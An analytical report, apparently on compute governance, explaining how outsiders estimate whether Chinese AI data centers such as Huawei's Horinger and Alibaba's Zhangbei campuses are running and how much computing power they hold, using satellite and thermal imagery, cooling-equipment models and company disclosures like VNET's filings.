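The Federation of American Scientists concludes that satellite images are good for following construction but "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch". Sharp images of new places are expensive, the buildings can look generic, and smaller data centers may be inside existing commercial or industrial buildings, which may have been converted without clearing any land.

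In the Federation's own case in Ajman, an image from 3 May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, shows two fenced construction yards and some temporary white storage units. An analyst who saw it would have known that someone was planning to build something, but nothing in it indicated a data center.

Epoch AI has nevertheless found sites that it wasn't looking for. While searching for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, it noticed other data centers nearby and identified them as Amazon's and Microsoft's. This success for satellite images doesn't contradict the Federation, because Epoch AI was already looking closely at a place where it expected a data center, and it knew what the large American companies' buildings looked like.

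Cottier and Bye describe a broad search across China's major hubs, followed by a detailed review of several of the largest candidates. They found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Huawei's Horinger campus: VNET's in Ulanqab and another Huawei campus in Wuhu, in the eastern province of Anhui. This is fairly good evidence about the hubs but weaker evidence about the rest of the country, where the search could more easily miss a site like Chindata's in Datong, which is outside the official clusters.

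Software could in principle search everywhere for data centers by looking for large roofs, but it would also flag thousands of warehouses. *Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection* (2026) reports that large warehouse halls are relatively easy to detect in 10-meter images because of their size. Simpler methods sometimes confuse the roofs with the pavement around them, and the results depend on the season of the image.

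No one seems to have published a test, with error rates, of a program that detects data centers specifically. The Federation of American Scientists describes automatic detection as still mainly conceptual. A detection program would need many labeled training images, and distinguishing data centers from other industrial buildings would still be difficult.

Even a very accurate program would produce many false alarms, because data centers are rare among large buildings. Suppose a region has 100,000 large industrial buildings, of which 1,000 are data centers. A program that found 95% of the data centers and wrongly flagged only 1% of the other buildings would give 950 correct results and 990 false ones. Checking all 1,940 in sharper images would cost nearly $400,000 at $200 per image. Searching only the industrial parks named in official documents would be far cheaper, but it would miss the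 unannounced sites elsewhere that the program was meant to find.

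## Signs that a site is running: heat, fans, vapor and snow

A data center can look finished for months before it does any computing. The servers may arrive late, the grid connection may not be ready, or the owner may have no customers, as at many of China's idle centers. In March 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) listed four buildings at a well-documented site in Texas as structurally complete and roofed but not yet confirmed to be running.

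A working data center differs from a finished building that isn't running yet mainly in the heat it gives off. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which the cooling equipment must remove day and night. An outsider can look for this heat with a thermal sensor, or look for side effects such as spinning fans, vapor and melted snow. The published evidence on Chinese sites so far consists of side effects.

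### Where the heat goes

A campus that draws 200 MW and covers 20 hectares (200,000 square meters) gives off an average of 1,000 watts of heat per square meter, about as much as midday sunlight delivers. David Sailor of Arizona State University told the Arizona Daily Star that the largest data centers can reach 6,000 watts per square meter, compared with 10 to 100 for ordinary city buildings and cars.

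Little of that heat leaves as radiation, so it is not easy to see from space. Ground at 15°C radiates about 390 watts per square meter. To radiate another 1,000, the whole campus would have to be at about 120°C. Instead, fans carry most of the heat away in moderately warm air. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) gives the exhaust from air-cooled equipment as 8 to 14°C above the surrounding air. At a difference of 10°C, removing 200 MW takes about 20 tons of air every second.

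Thermal sensors detect this plume poorly because they work at wavelengths that pass easily through air, and air emits very little at those wavelengths. The plume also mixes quickly with the surrounding air. Sailor's team drove cars with temperature sensors around four Phoenix data centers of 36 to 169 MW and found that the air downwind was on average only 0.7 to 0.9°C warmer than the air upwind. The warming was detectable up to about 500 meters away.

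Evaporative cooling towers are harder still to see in a thermal image, because evaporating water absorbs heat without getting hotter. Evaporating about 80 liters of water a second could carry away the whole 200 MW. A thermal image of a data center therefore mostly shows solid parts warmed by the escaping heat, such as chiller casings, fan openings and transformers.

### From infrared to a temperature

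A thermal measurement takes four steps:

1. The sensor records the infrared radiation arriving from each patch of ground.
2. Software converts it into a *brightness temperature*, the temperature at which a perfect emitter would radiate that much.
3. A correction for the air in between and for the surface material gives an estimate of the surface temperature. Bare metal, for instance, radiates weakly and looks colder than it is.
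4. The analyst compares the site with its surroundings or with its own past.

Pixel size matters most in the last step. The table uses a building of 100 by 200 meters.

| Sensor | Pixel width in thermal images | How often | Pixels on the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODIS on the Terra satellite (free) | About 1 km | Twice a day | 0.02 |
| Landsat 8 or 9 (free) | 100 m | Every 16 days for each satellite | 2 |
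| ECOSTRESS on the International Space Station (free) | 70 m | About every 4 days | 4 |
| HotSat-2 (commercial) | 3.5 m | Up to daily, to order | About 1,600 |

Landsat's thermal data usually come in 30-meter pixels, but these are resampled from the coarser sensor resolution given in the table. *HeatMat* (2026), a study of building materials and city heat, puts the accuracy of Landsat's surface temperatures at about 3°C. If cooling units cover a fifth of a 100-meter pixel and are 10°C warmer than everything else in it, the pixel warms by only 2°C. An analyst might still notice the difference by comparing the pixel with its neighbors, because many errors affect neighboring pixels equally and cancel out. A single cooling tower fan would be too small to detect, since it covers only about 1/400 of the pixel.

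HotSat-2, a thermal imaging satellite, can distinguish individual rows of equipment. The British company SatVu launched it on 30 March 2026, and UP42's marketplace listing *SatVu* offers its images of any part of the world, each covering 4.5 by 3.5 kilometers. The sensor uses a narrower band of wavelengths by day than at night, probably to keep out reflected sunlight.

Night images are better for this work because the daytime sun heats every roof and car park nearby. *Optimizing Urban Critical Green Space Development Using Machine Learning* (2025) recommends using day and night data together to identify temperature anomalies. Winter images also help, because the noon sun over Inner Mongolia delivers less than half as much heat to flat ground in late December as in June, while the servers give off about the same amount year-round. But cold outdoor air does much of the cooling in winter, so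 some chillers may be off at a site that is working normally.

Clouds block infrared from the ground in any season. *Urban Heat MiniCubes* (2026) explains that a cloudy pixel reads colder than the surface beneath it. A busy data center under thin cloud could therefore look idle.

An analyst who compares a site with its own past needs a second site as a control, to avoid attributing the weather's effect to the data center. Suppose a data center's roof is at −12°C one January night and −6°C a year later, while a warehouse roof next door goes from −12°C to −10°C. The weather explains two of the six degrees of warming, and the other four may come from the data center.

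### What thermal studies have found

The largest study so far, *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues, 2026), did not use that control. It started from a list of 8,472 data centers and looked at those outside dense cities. Using satellite surface temperatures on a 500-meter grid for 2004 to 2024, it compared each place with its own average over previous years. After a data center opened, the surface was 2.07°C warmer on average, with a range from 0.3 to 9.1°C, and the study reports a rise of 1°C as far as 4.5 kilometers away.

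Waste heat can't explain this warming. Judge (2026) notes in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* that most of the sites were only around 10–20 MW. Spread over a circle 4.5 kilometers in radius, 20 MW is 0.3 watts per square meter. Ground that is 1°C warmer radiates about 5 watts per square meter more, so the data center would supply only a small fraction of the heat the warming requires.

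Judge, who works for the Uptime Institute, an industry body, attributes the rise to concrete roofs and car parks. This explanation is more plausible close to the building, but it doesn't fit the timing. Marinoni and colleagues found a sudden jump when a data center opened, and the roof is usually in place months earlier. Something in the analysis may be producing the jump. Either way, the result can't be used to test whether a particular site is running.

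Sharper data on single sites are more promising, though the published examples include few measurements. A poster from HAQAST (2025), a NASA applied-science team, shows a data center in Atlanta visibly warmer than its surroundings in Landsat images from the first half of 2022. The poster gives no temperatures, and a large dark roof might look similarly warm.

In December 2025 SatVu (2025) released a 3.5-meter image of a data center in Rockdale, Texas, that shows some chillers and transformers warm and others cold. An analyst would want this kind of detail for a half-filled Chinese campus. SatVu said the image revealed "near-real-time activity", but Payload, a space news outlet, reports that HotSat-1 took it before the satellite's camera failed. According to ESA's *About HotSat-1*, the satellite worked only from June to December 2023, so the image was at least about two years old when SatVu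 released it.

SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) tells investors that the company's satellites can detect when a data center goes live, often days or weeks before any announcement. This may well be right, but SatVu gives no dated example of a data center to support it. When the article appeared in January 2026, HotSat-1 had stopped working and HotSat-2 had not yet launched. The article also promises monitoring "regardless of weather", but under UP42's terms, customers placing a standard order can't set the cloud limit below 25%.

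SatVu's *Hot or Not* gives a better example from a gas export plant, where two thermal images taken at different times show different turbines running. Comparing images of the same site over time should also work for data centers, although turbine exhausts are far hotter than chillers.

Nobody seems to have published an English-language thermal study of a named Chinese data center, or a figure for the smallest data center that each sensor can detect. Marinoni and colleagues used a worldwide list but report no result for any Chinese site.

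In the United States, analysts can get closer with drones. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to determine when a site starts running. SynMax, which sells energy data, flew a thermal camera over four 52 MW units at Red Oak, Texas, and found two running and two complete but idle. The same method confirmed that the first two units at Abilene were running. Even so, sources disagree on when they started. The developer, Crusoe, gave 30 September 2025, while an industry database that SynMax cites has 31 July.

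Drones aren't practical for outsiders studying sites in China, because someone would have to stand near the site and fly a camera over it, at the risk of breaking Chinese rules on airspace and surveying. Outsiders therefore have to rely on satellites, and for now mostly on ordinary satellite photographs.

### Colored ghosts over moving fans

The best visible sign at Huawei's Horinger campus is what Cottier and Bye call "ghosts", colored smears over the fans of its cooling towers. Many satellites record the red, green and blue parts of an image at slightly different times, which can be a fraction of a second apart, and software then overlays them. A moving fan blade smears because it is in a different place in each color, while the roof looks normal because it hasn't moved.

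A fan turning at 150 revolutions a minute, for example, moves 90 degrees in a tenth of a second. If it had four evenly spaced blades, each would end up where the next had been, and the fan would appear still. This is unlikely to hide every fan on a roof, since fans often run at different speeds.

Epoch AI relied partly on ghosts to judge that Buildings 1, 4 and 5 were running, though it saw them on only some of each building's fans. Misaligned colors could produce a similar smear, but they would also leave colored edges on nearby walls and pipes. Wind is harder to rule out, because it can turn an unpowered fan. Seeing several ghosts on one building while the fans on a neighboring building are motionless would be good evidence against wind.

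All of Epoch AI's examples at Horinger are on cooling towers. The fans on air-cooled chillers are much smaller, only about three pixels across in the sharpest commercial images, so ghosts on them would be harder to recognize. Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei relies on chillers, which may be why the evidence there is of a different kind.

### Vapor and snow

The 5 March 2026 image of Horinger appears to show condensed vapor above some of Building 1's cooling towers. A tower releases warm, very damp air, which can form a cloud when it mixes with cold air because the mixture contains more water than it can hold as vapor. For example, saturated air at 25°C holds 23 grams of water per cubic meter. If it mixes with an equal volume of half-saturated air at 0°C, the mixture contains nearly 13 grams per cubic meter but can hold only about 11, and the rest condenses. On a hot, dry afternoon, the same tower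 may release more water without forming a visible cloud.

Thin cloud or steam from a heating plant can look like a cooling tower's plume, so the plume has to start at the tower. A missing plume is weak evidence, as is a summer image, because the weather may have kept any visible sign from forming.

In the March image, though, Epoch AI could compare Building 4 with Building 1 in the same weather. Building 4 had cooling towers but no vapor, and a crane was still over it, so Epoch AI concluded that it was not yet running at full capacity. Some servers could still have been on, because a lightly loaded building might not make a visible plume.

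In its Zhangbei entry for 23 December 2025, Epoch AI notes that some chillers on Buildings 4 and 5 appear to have snow in their fan openings. It infers that these chillers were off and the others were on, because warm exhaust would melt the snow.

Exhaust from a working fan may not be warm enough to melt snow. Sailor's team measured exhaust 8 to 14°C warmer than the air in Phoenix, and with that difference it would still be below freezing on a −15°C day. Operators can slow the fans in cold weather, which makes the exhaust warmer, and a strong upward draft would keep loose snow out anyway. A snow-free fan opening is therefore a fair sign that the fan is working, although wind, sunshine or a worker could also clear it.

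Snow in an opening is better evidence, but only about that chiller. Data centers keep spare chillers for breakdowns and need fewer running in the cold, so a fully working building could easily have snow on several. To tell whether a chiller is a spare or serves an empty hall, an analyst would want to know what share of the openings were blocked and whether the same ones were blocked after the next snowfall. Epoch AI doesn't give that share.

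Its timeline nevertheless raises the campus from 85 MW to 169 MW on 3 January 2026, the date by which all three newer buildings (4 to 6) were expected to have finished their upgrade. No later sharp image was available to confirm this. The snow shows that some cooling was probably on in two of those buildings, but about half of the 169 MW rests on the expectation that the upgrade was finished.

### Parked cars

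Epoch AI also noted cars parked in front of Building 4 at Horinger in May 2026. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain*, which covers an American site, calls ghosts on many fans and cars at the entrances, taken together, "strong evidence" that two buildings are running. The Federation of American Scientists gives vehicles less weight, since by themselves they show only that staff are likely on site.

These views are compatible, because Epoch AI uses the cars as supporting evidence for what the fans show. Builders and server installers also drive to work, so the car park is likely to be full shortly before a building opens. An empty car park may mean only that the satellite passed over on a holiday.

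### False signs and missing ones

Before a data center opens, engineers often test its cooling with load banks, which are large electric heaters that stand in for the servers. During a test the fans turn, the cooling towers steam and the chillers warm up, even though the building may not contain any chips. Tests are temporary, so signs in two images taken a month or more apart are much better evidence that the site is running than signs in one.

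A thermal image also can't show what kind of computing produces the heat. The Rockdale site in SatVu's image belongs to a bitcoin mining company, and its thermal pattern wouldn't distinguish it from a site training language models. Moving fans don't show which chips are inside or how hard they are working, either. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a satellite photograph doesn't reveal fan speed, which would in any case depend on the weather as well as the servers.

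A missing sign is weaker evidence than a visible one. Suppose a running building shows some sign in half of all sharp images. An analyst who starts with even odds that the building is running should lower the chance to one in three after one sharp image without a sign, and to one in nine after three. The chance would be higher if all three images were from summer, when vapor and snow are unlikely.

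Gaps between images also make the dates less precise. Building 4 at Horinger could have reached full operation at any time in the 68 days between the March image without vapor and the May image with moving fans.

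## From cooling equipment to power and chip numbers

The fans and chillers that show whether a building is running also indicate how much computing equipment it can hold. A building that can remove 100 MW of heat can hold somewhat less than 100 MW of computing equipment. Epoch AI counts the cooling units in a sharp satellite image and estimates how much heat they can remove. It converts this into IT power, then into a number of chips, and then into H100-equivalents (H100e).

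Cooling equipment can be used to estimate IT power fairly well, but estimates of the number of chips are less reliable because they depend on which chips the building holds, and a photograph of the roof doesn't show that.

### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI built its cooling model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model estimates a unit's capacity from its type and from features visible from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit takes up. Air-cooled chillers and cooling towers have separate versions of the model. This formula then gives the IT power:

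IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The *cooling overhead* corrects for heat from power supplies and lights, which the cooling units must remove along with heat from the computers. Total cooling capacity lies between IT power and facility power, so the overhead is between 1 and the peak PUE.

The model's figure of 210.5 MW for Google's Omaha building comes from seven cooling towers with two fans each, or about 30 MW per tower. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the building's IT power should be between 175 and 210 MW.

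The permit that matched this figure gives a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. An industry rule of thumb equates 3 gallons a minute with one "ton" of cooling tower capacity, or 4,396 watts, so the permit implies a capacity of 212 MW. Both figures describe how much heat the towers can remove, so the match doesn't show how much the building produces.

### How accurate the power estimates are

Product specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on operating conditions. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. Where it had some other reference value, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it.

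The 77–118% range probably makes the model look slightly better than it is. The largest error was higher before Epoch AI tuned the model, partly on the same reference data. Some of the reference values are themselves estimates, such as IT power calculated from a reported number of chips.

A separate Epoch AI analysis is a better guide to how accurate an estimate is likely to be at a new site. It suggests that an IT power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 MW, the true value would therefore be between 71 and 140 MW in about four cases out of five.

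Combining several sources can reduce the error. Epoch AI has six estimates of facility power per building for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which range from 139 to 190 MW. Some come from direct reports of power capacity and others from the cooling and chip models. The highest is only 37% above the lowest. Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis is a less convincing test. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, which it describes as in line with the published 300 MW. That is true, but a range this wide would also have fitted a site of 220 or 480 MW.

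The calibration relies mainly on American sites, including Omaha, Abilene and Memphis. All 13 data centers in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* were in the United States. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test against a known power figure at a Chinese site.

The model could be less accurate in China if Chinese chillers remove a different amount of heat per fan, or if Chinese builders install more spare units. A campus with a quarter more cooling than it needs would look about a quarter too large. Researchers could check the model directly if they found an environmental assessment that listed the cooling equipment of a building visible in satellite images.

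### From megawatts to chips

A chip needs more power than its own specification suggests, because it shares a server with processors, memory and networking equipment, and the building contains other computing equipment too. Epoch AI therefore uses this formula:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

*Chip power* is the maximum power of one chip alone, usually taken from its data sheet. *Server overhead* is the power of a whole AI server divided by the power of its AI chips. *IT overhead* is the power of all the computing equipment divided by the power of the AI servers. Epoch AI sets IT overhead at 1.14. For Nvidia chips, it calculates server overhead from data sheets. For other chips, it uses 1.74 as the product of the two overheads, based on one of Nvidia's server designs.

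For example, an H100 is rated at 700 watts. Multiplying by 1.74 gives roughly 1.2 kW of IT power per chip, so 100 MW would support about 82,000 H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a figure of about 6 MW for 5,000 H100s, which is also about 1.2 kW each.

Multiplying the number of chips by the H100e value of each one then gives the site's computing performance.

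When the number and type of chips are public, Epoch AI can calculate the power from them instead. It trusts this method more than counting cooling units but seldom has the necessary information. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an Epoch AI entry that lists 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips as operational, based partly on Elon Musk's tweets.

Published chip counts can be ambiguous too. Nvidia's GB200 combines two B200 chips, so "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 or 100,000 B200s. In Epoch AI's experience, a phrase like "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually means 50,000 B200s.

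If nobody has disclosed which chips a data center uses, Epoch AI infers them from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. For example, it assumes that a Google data center running in early 2026 had a mix of two generations of Google's own chips. For Chinese companies, Epoch AI estimates purchases of Nvidia chips from Nvidia's reported revenue in China, including sales of the H20, H800 and A800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. It does not explicitly model smuggled chips.

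The choice of chip matters a great deal, as Epoch AI's estimates for different sites show. The table scales these estimates to 100 MW of IT power. The figure for Nvidia's newer B300 is for a Meta data center in Aiken and comes from *AI data centers updates*, Epoch AI's log of changes to its estimates.

| Chips | Basis for the calculation | H100e per 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | Alibaba Zhangbei, 32,000 H100e at 169 MW | 19,000 |
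| Huawei Ascend, mostly 910C | Huawei Horinger, 81,000 H100e at 170 MW | 48,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 5,000 chips at about 6 MW | 83,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | Meta Aiken, 147,000 H100e at 129 MW | 114,000 |

Two buildings with identical cooling could therefore differ sixfold in computing performance. The range of plausible chips is narrower at most Chinese sites, because American export controls have blocked legal sales of the fastest Nvidia chips there. But even the two chips in the table that Chinese companies could readily buy, the H20 and the 910C, differ by a factor of about 2.5.

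### Huawei's Horinger campus, step by step

Cottier and Bye's estimate for Horinger uses all of these steps. Only some of them rest on satellite images.

| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the sparsely cooled North zone | Four AI buildings | Images |
| Count and measure the cooling units | 286 MW | Images and the cooling model |
| Allow for empty racks | About 217 MW | A reported 76% occupancy rate |
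| Leave out the building that isn't running yet | 170 MW | Images and a completion filing |
| Infer the chips | About 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B | Estimated Huawei sales and a four-month lag |
| Convert to H100e | 81,000 | Huawei's disclosures about its chips |

The images show differences that an estimate from floor area would miss. The buildings are nearly identical in shape, but Epoch AI's timeline attributes 83 MW to Building 5 and 42 to 46 MW to each of the other three AI buildings.

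The 76% is the reported share of racks in use across all of Horinger New Area, which also contains data centers for state telecom companies, so Huawei's AI buildings could easily be fuller or emptier. The three running buildings would have about 224 MW and 107,000 H100e with every rack in use, or about 112 MW and 53,000 H100e with half in use.

This adjustment also changes what "IT power" means. By the usual definition, the capacity of the four buildings is 286 MW, because the cooling exists whether or not the racks are full. The adjusted figure of 217 MW is closer to the capacity Huawei has filled with servers. An analyst comparing Horinger with another site needs to check that both figures are adjusted for empty racks.

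To identify the chips, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei installs chips four months after selling them, and matched each building's opening date to estimated Huawei sales. Building 1 was running by June 2025, so its chips would have been sold around February 2025, when Huawei was selling both the 910C and the older 910B. They estimate that Building 1 has mostly 910Cs and some 910Bs, and that the other three buildings have only 910Cs.

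A slightly different lag would therefore mostly affect Building 1, which accounts for 19,000 of the 81,000 H100e. A larger risk comes from applying sales figures, which describe Huawei's average customer, to Huawei's own campus. Huawei may have kept its newest chips for itself, or sold them to outside buyers first and filled its own buildings with older ones.

The power formula can be checked against Building 2, which isn't running yet. Epoch AI expects it to add 46 MW and about 30,000 910Cs, or about 1.5 kW of IT power per chip. Dividing by 1.74 gives just under 900 watts for the chip itself. At 0.76 H100e each, these chips would supply about 23,000 H100e, matching the increase in Epoch AI's timeline.

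As another check, Cottier and Bye compared the site with Huawei's total output. They estimate that Horinger had used 11% of all 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026, which they consider plausible. This shows that Huawei had enough chips to fill the campus, but 5% or 20% would probably have looked plausible too.

The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, so the top is almost four times the bottom. The cooling model's estimates are accurate to within a factor of 1.4 at 80% confidence, which corresponds to about 1.54 at 90% if over- and underestimates by the same factor are equally likely. If this were the only source of error, the interval would be about 53,000 to 125,000. The extra width has to come from other assumptions, such as those about the chips and the share of racks in use.

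On 6 November 2026, less than a week before Cottier and Bye published the estimate for the campus, Epoch AI lowered it from 184 to 170 MW and from 89,000 to 81,000 H100e. Epoch AI had previously assumed 118,000 chips, all 910Cs.

Building 6 is still under construction, so there is no finished set of cooling units to count. Epoch AI instead calculated its power from a report that the building can support 100,000 AI chips, applying the 76% occupancy rate and assuming that the chips would be Huawei's Ascend 950DT. Because the 135 MW that this building adds to the campus's projected total is based on the reported chip count, it can't be used to confirm that count.

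### How a different chip changed Zhangbei

Alibaba's Zhangbei campus shows how much the assumed chip can affect an estimate of computing performance. One Epoch AI page gives the campus 66,000 H100e as of 23 December 2025, while another, updated on 14 July 2026, gives 16,000 for the same date. Both pages list an IT power of 85 MW.

The lower figure is newer. Epoch AI's table of the world's largest data centers lists Zhangbei at 66,000 H100e for that date. The table presents events up to 28 May 2026 as observed and those from 21 June as still to come, so Epoch AI must have compiled it between those dates, at least three weeks before the July update.

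Both pages use the same December satellite image and describe it in the same words, including the snow in some of the chillers' fan openings, but the assumed chip changed. The July page estimates that the campus uses Nvidia H20s, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules.

Globaia's copy of Epoch AI's data lists 213,211 H20s at Zhangbei in January 2026. Epoch AI puts the campus at 169 MW and 32,000 H100e for that month. Each H20 therefore counts as 0.15 H100e, although it needs about 0.8 kW of IT power. 85 MW of H100s would supply about 71,000 H100e. The old figure of 66,000 H100e is close to this, so Epoch AI had probably assumed chips about as efficient as the H100.

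The H20 is a reasonable assumption because Nvidia could legally sell it in China for much of the period when Alibaba was building. But the 16,000 estimate depends on that assumption. If the campus used the same mix of Huawei chips as Horinger, 85 MW would power about 40,000 H100e.

The H100e unit also undervalues the H20 for some work, an example of ChinaTalk's warning that counting operations alone is not enough. Nvidia cut the chip's arithmetic speed but kept its memory fast. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains that memory speed is often the main limit when a language model generates text. The H100e figure for the H20s at Zhangbei may therefore understate how useful they are for running chatbots.

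Epoch AI made a similar revision to its estimate for Huawei's campus in Wuhu on 6 November 2026. It cut the computing capacity from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, a drop of 45%, but lowered the power only from 199 to 197 MW. The new estimate has far fewer 910Cs and adds several other kinds of chip, including 83,600 H20s.

Six days after this revision, Cottier and Bye described Wuhu as likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. That is true of its power and projected performance, but on Epoch AI's revised figures Wuhu currently has about a third less computing performance than Horinger.

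Epoch AI's cost estimates can't help determine which chips a data center uses, because Epoch AI assumes $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power whatever the hardware. Both Zhangbei pages therefore give a cost of $3.2 billion for the 85 MW, although one page's figure for computing performance is four times the other's.

### Misread cooling and hidden cooling

The power estimate can also be badly wrong if the analyst misidentifies the cooling equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI applied its model for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. It later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. These don't evaporate water, so they remove much less heat than cooling towers with similar fans.

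Epoch AI noticed this error because the answer was absurd. A smaller mistake, such as estimating 120 MW for a building that has 60 MW, could look reasonable and would be easier to make when the image is blurry.

This kind of error could affect two of the Chinese sites. The roofs at Horinger have both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, so the analyst has to classify each group correctly. Epoch AI lists the cooling type at Zhangbei as "unknown", although its timeline describes the units as chillers.

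The cooling model doesn't cover data centers with little visible cooling equipment. Amazon's standard design, for example, has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as AI servers use more power in the same space.

A lack of visible cooling doesn't always rule out AI chips. The case for leaving out Horinger's North zone is stronger because Huawei's AI buildings on the same campus have many cooling towers and chillers. Leaving out a building because it has no visible cooling would be risky if the analyst had never seen the same company's other AI buildings.

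### How much can images reveal about computing power?

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing resources behind AI, argued that satellite images have limited value for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, their main reason was that images reveal little about the number and type of chips in a data center or how much power it consumes.

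The Federation accepts that satellites can't see chips or other indoor equipment, but says images can still confirm a company's claims about construction and visible equipment and support broad estimates of capacity. It also suggests looking at images taken before the roof goes on, because the floor layout may show how many rows of racks the builders plan to install.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The Federation recommends satellite images for checking construction and infrastructure "rather than for measuring compute". Heim and Pilz wrote roughly a year before Epoch AI launched its data center hub, so they didn't have its accuracy figures.

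Those capacity estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4, which is good enough to tell a 50 MW site from a 200 MW one. This suggests that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about power, although they were writing about consumption rather than capacity. A photograph doesn't show fan speed, so it gives only a rough idea of how much electricity a site is using.

Heim and Pilz still seem right about the type of chip. At Zhangbei, a new assumption about the chips cut the estimate to a quarter of its previous value without any new image. The accuracy tests compare power and cooling capacity, and they don't identify chips. An analyst needs other evidence, such as a tender or a company statement, to establish which chips are inside.

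Analysts can't work out the number of chips from an image without knowing the chip type, but they can use a power estimate to set an upper limit. For example, Epoch AI lists Envision's facility in Ulanqab, designed for up to 1 million AI chips, as operating since 1 November 2026 with 118 MW. Even with H20s, which need about 0.8 kW each, that is enough power for at most about 150,000 chips. If the power estimate is roughly right, the part now running holds far fewer chips than the advertised maximum.

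*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises a different objection, that governments may deliberately hide their chips. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs only about as much power as 5,500 American homes, and twenty such clusters would have as many chips as one 100,000-chip site. According to the study, a government could probably hide the extra cooling fairly easily. Epoch AI's accuracy figures don't address this objection because they come from large commercial sites whose owners had not tried to disguise them.

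## Company disclosures and job postings

In investor reports and job postings, companies sometimes reveal whose chips are in a data center, which a photograph of the roof can't show. They do so for their own reasons, though, and seldom for the sites researchers most want to identify.

### Who has to disclose

Publicly traded data center operators publish the most, because they sell capacity and investors want to know how much they have. VNET, which trades on Nasdaq, filed its 2025 annual report with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in April 2026. GDS, one of its main rivals, trades on both Nasdaq and the Hong Kong exchange, whose rules require it to announce its US filings there too, as in its *Overseas Regulatory Announcement*. Matching figures in the New York and Hong Kong filings therefore come from a single source.

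| Who | What it normally has to publish | What it can often leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Operator listed in New York or Hong Kong | Audited accounts, main risks, important events | Tenants' names, figures for single buildings |
| Company listed in Shanghai or Shenzhen | The same, plus large contracts and investments | A customer's name, if it is a trade secret |
| Company that sells bonds to the public | A prospectus with its debts and main projects | Details of smaller sites |
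| Data center property fund | The building, its leases and its valuation | The firm whose servers are inside |
| Private company without public bonds | Very little | Nearly everything about its sites |

Mainland rules on large contracts can reveal unexpected companies. Yicai's *China's Hec Tech Jumps After Landing Another Computing Services Deal* (2026) reports that HEC Technology, a Shanghai-listed supplier of electronic materials, announced a computing contract in July worth up to 15 billion yuan, its third above 10 billion in two months. Under the second contract, according to Yicai's *China's Hec Tech Pens Second Big AI Computing Services Deal* (2026), a two-month-old subsidiary would buy and install servers to the client's specifications, maintain them, and lease out the computing power.

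HEC didn't name its clients. HEC would probably own the chips, while the user could be a famous AI company that doesn't appear in any of the documents. The Xiaogan filing lists H200 servers at 2.4 million yuan each. At that price, 15 billion yuan would buy about 6,000 servers, or 50,000 chips. The true number is probably lower, because the 15 billion yuan also covers years of maintenance.

Property funds give more detail about fewer buildings. China's first two data center funds began trading in August 2025. The one listed in Shanghai holds a GDS data center in Kunshan, and the one listed in Shenzhen holds A-18, a building in Langfang, near Beijing, that the operator Range developed. Each prospectus describes a known building and its leases, which makes it useful for checking other methods. The prospectuses are much less useful for finding new sites because these funds buy buildings that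 already earn rent. The tenant named on a lease may be a telecom operator that resells the space to an internet company.

Bond prospectuses can name projects that are still under construction, but operators also borrow heavily from banks, whose loan files are private. At the end of June 2026, the operator VNET owed about 18.6 billion yuan in loans and 4.8 billion in convertible notes, which are bonds that holders can exchange for shares.

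### VNET's results, line by line

In its results for the second quarter of 2026, VNET (2026) reports its wholesale business, which rents large blocks of capacity to big customers, in megawatts. It reports its retail business, which rents single cabinets, by number of cabinets, so the megawatt figures exclude retail. A large AI cluster would almost certainly be in the wholesale business.

The table shows these results alongside VNET's for the previous quarter and the September figures from *Vnet is said to secure data centre deal with TikTok owner ByteDance* (Cao and Cai, 2026).

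| Wholesale capacity, MW | June 2025 | Sept. 2025 | Dec. 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In service | 674 | 783 | 889 | 907 | 1,007 |
| Committed to customers | 674 | – | – | 869 | 970 |
| Used by customers | 511 | 582 | 623 | 687 | 744 |

The last two rows are the easiest to confuse. In June 2026 customers had signed for 96.3% of the capacity in service but were using only 73.9% of it. The difference, 226 MW, was under contract but idle, and it exceeds Epoch AI's estimate for the whole Bayin campus in Ulanqab. An analyst who mistook the 96.3% for the share in use would count chips that nobody had installed.

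A delay in filling data halls is normal in the industry. *GDS Q3 2026* (Sean, 2026) reports that GDS's halls take 12 months to fill and that VNET had 330 MW not yet in use as of November.

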